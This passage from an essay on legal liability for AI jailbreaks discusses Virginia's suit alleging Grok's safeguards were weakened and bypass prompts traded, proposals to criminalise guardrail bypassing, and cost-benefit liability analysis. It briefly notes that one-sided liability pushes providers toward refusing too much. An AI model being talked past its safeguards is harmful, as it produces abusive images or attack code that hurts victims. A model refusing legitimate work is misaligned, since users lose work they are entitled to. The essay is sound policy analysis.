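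Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that Virginia accuses the companies of removing standard safeguards to attract users. Like Asato, the state quotes an instruction to "assume good intent". It adds that, under Grok's published instructions, words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. Virginia says that limiting image generation to paying customers "simply made that generation profitable".

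In its suit, Virginia uses jailbreaking as evidence against the provider. It alleges that users openly traded prompts for getting around Grok's remaining limits, and that the companies failed to fix the weaknesses promptly. xAI replies that it quickly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police. Records of when the company learned of and blocked each prompt could settle much of this disagreement.

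Consumer protection law lets the states avoid some difficult questions, such as whether Grok caused each victim's injury. Virginia argues that the companies misled the public by claiming to have safeguards that they hadn't properly implemented or enforced. On this theory, a published rule against abuse could count against a provider that rarely enforces it, because customers may have relied on the rule. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, so 10,000 violations would come to $25 million. The case is at an early stage, and the allegations haven't been proven.

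### Arguments for holding users responsible

A person who disguises a request to get around a refusal has chosen to do wrong, and usually nobody else knows what they plan to do with the answer. As with the knife manufacturer, it seems unfair to punish a company for somebody else's decision, especially one the person worked hard to hide. Punishment would also leave honest customers with higher prices or a worse product.

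Liability might also deter users, especially if the law punished the bypass itself. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes criminal offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI agent's guardrails. Unlike a ban from one service, a conviction would still affect someone who switched to another. Someone who innocently rephrased a question would not have acted knowingly, but a security tester usually would have, so such a law would need an exception for good-faith research.

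Krook doesn't think users should carry all the responsibility. He also proposes strict liability offences for developers where the public is harmed or the risks are systemic. He worries about a "responsibility gap", in which an agent does something that neither the user nor the developer intended or could predict. One of his examples is prompt injection by a stranger.

### Arguments for holding providers responsible

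The provider controls the safeguards, and a single change to them affects everyone who might try the same trick. The user controls only his own conduct, and the victim may have no control at all.

The provider also knows more than a single jailbreaker, who sees only his own conversation. Its logs may contain thousands of attempts, so it can tell which techniques are spreading. But basing liability on what a provider knows gives it a reason to monitor less, since flagging an account could make it liable. Courts can reduce this problem by asking what a reasonable provider would have known, so that monitoring less doesn't protect a company from liability.

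Providers can usually afford to compensate a victim, while many users can't. That alone is a poor reason to blame anyone, since a rich company may have done nothing wrong, but it often determines whether the victim gets any compensation.

Heavier liability would also hurt people who never jailbreak anything, because a provider that is liable for every harmful answer but not for wrongful refusals will tend to refuse too much.

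### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, proposed a way to compare such arguments in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He suggested placing the cost of an accident on the party that could avoid it most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. That party then has a reason to take precautions whenever they cost less than the accidents they prevent.

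Suppose, for illustration, that users of an AI service cause 1,000 harms a year, each costing a victim $50,000. A safeguard that costs $10 million would prevent 60% of them. Victims get compensation from only 5% of the responsible users.

Loss without the safeguard = 1,000 × $50,000 = $50 million

Loss prevented = 60% × $50 million = $30 million

Net saving = $30 million − $10 million = $20 million

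The safeguard is clearly worth buying, but whether the provider buys it depends on who has to pay for the harm.

| Who must pay | Does the provider gain by buying the safeguard? | Provider's cost | Loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only users | No | $0 | $47.5 million |
| The provider, for every harm | Yes | $30 million | $0 |
| The provider if it left out the safeguard, otherwise users | Yes | $10 million | $19 million |

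If only users are liable, the provider has little reason to spend $10 million to prevent losses that fall on other people. Users have little reason to hold back either, since a 5% chance of owing $50,000 is an expected cost of $2,500. The last row, which is close to a negligence rule, leads to the same precaution as making the provider pay for everything, but victims bear most of the harm the safeguard doesn't prevent.

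The user could avoid the harm at no cost by not causing it, which is a good reason to punish users who are caught. But a rule only changes the behaviour of people who expect it to be enforced against them, and in this example 95% of users never pay.

The result also depends on costs that the example leaves out. If the safeguard blocked legitimate work worth more than $20 million, it would do more harm than good. If more than two-thirds of the prevented harms moved to other services, the safeguard would prevent less than $10 million in losses and no longer be worth its price.

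### Sharing the responsibility

Courts can hold both the user and the provider liable. Suppose a jury assigns 70% of the blame for a $50,000 harm to the user and 30% to the provider. In some American states, each would owe only their own share. The victim would get $15,000 from the provider and, if there were a 5% chance of collecting the user's $35,000, another $1,750 on average. Under joint liability, which other states use at least in some cases, the victim could collect all $50,000 from the provider, which would then have to pursue the user for the other $35,000.

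The choice affects safety as well as compensation. If the provider always pays 30%, the $10 million safeguard reduces its bill by only $9 million, so buying it loses money. With a fixed share, the safeguard saves the provider more than it costs only if the share is above one-third. But juries can adjust the share to the provider's conduct. If buying the safeguard lowered the provider's share from 30% to 10%, its bill would fall from $15 million to $2 million, a saving of $13 million that exceeds the safeguard's cost.

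### A crude request and an expert bypass

If a man uploads a photo of a colleague and asks an image generator to undress her, and it complies at once, he has done wrong and should answer for it, but he hasn't bypassed any safeguard. The provider could have prevented the image with measures its competitors already use, and it had every reason to expect such requests. The system would probably be unlawful under the EU's ban. In England, the provider would struggle to deny that it could and should have prevented the misuse. It seems fair for the provider to bear a large share of the responsibility, and its rule against such images should do little to reduce that share.

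In another hypothetical case, a specialist spends three weeks defeating a model's safeguards, with help from other software, and uses the resulting code to attack a hospital. The provider had trained the model to refuse, run up-to-date classifiers and reviewed suspicious accounts. Another safeguard might have stopped him, but perhaps only by blocking a lot of ordinary security work. The user should bear most or all of the responsibility here. Making the provider pay would compensate the hospital, but it might not make the next attack less likely.

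An expert bypass can become a crude one if the specialist publishes the technique, because anyone can then copy it in a minute. The provider can also foresee exactly what those users will do, so its share of the blame should grow with each week it leaves the weakness open, as Virginia in effect argues about the prompts that Grok's users traded. But the provider should get reasonable time to respond, because a hurried fix can block a lot of harmless work.

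A victim usually can't tell which kind of case she has, because the prompts, the refusals and the dates of earlier reports are in the provider's records. If the provider claims there was an elaborate jailbreak, it may be the only party able to check. Under the EU's new directive, once a victim has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the provider proves otherwise.
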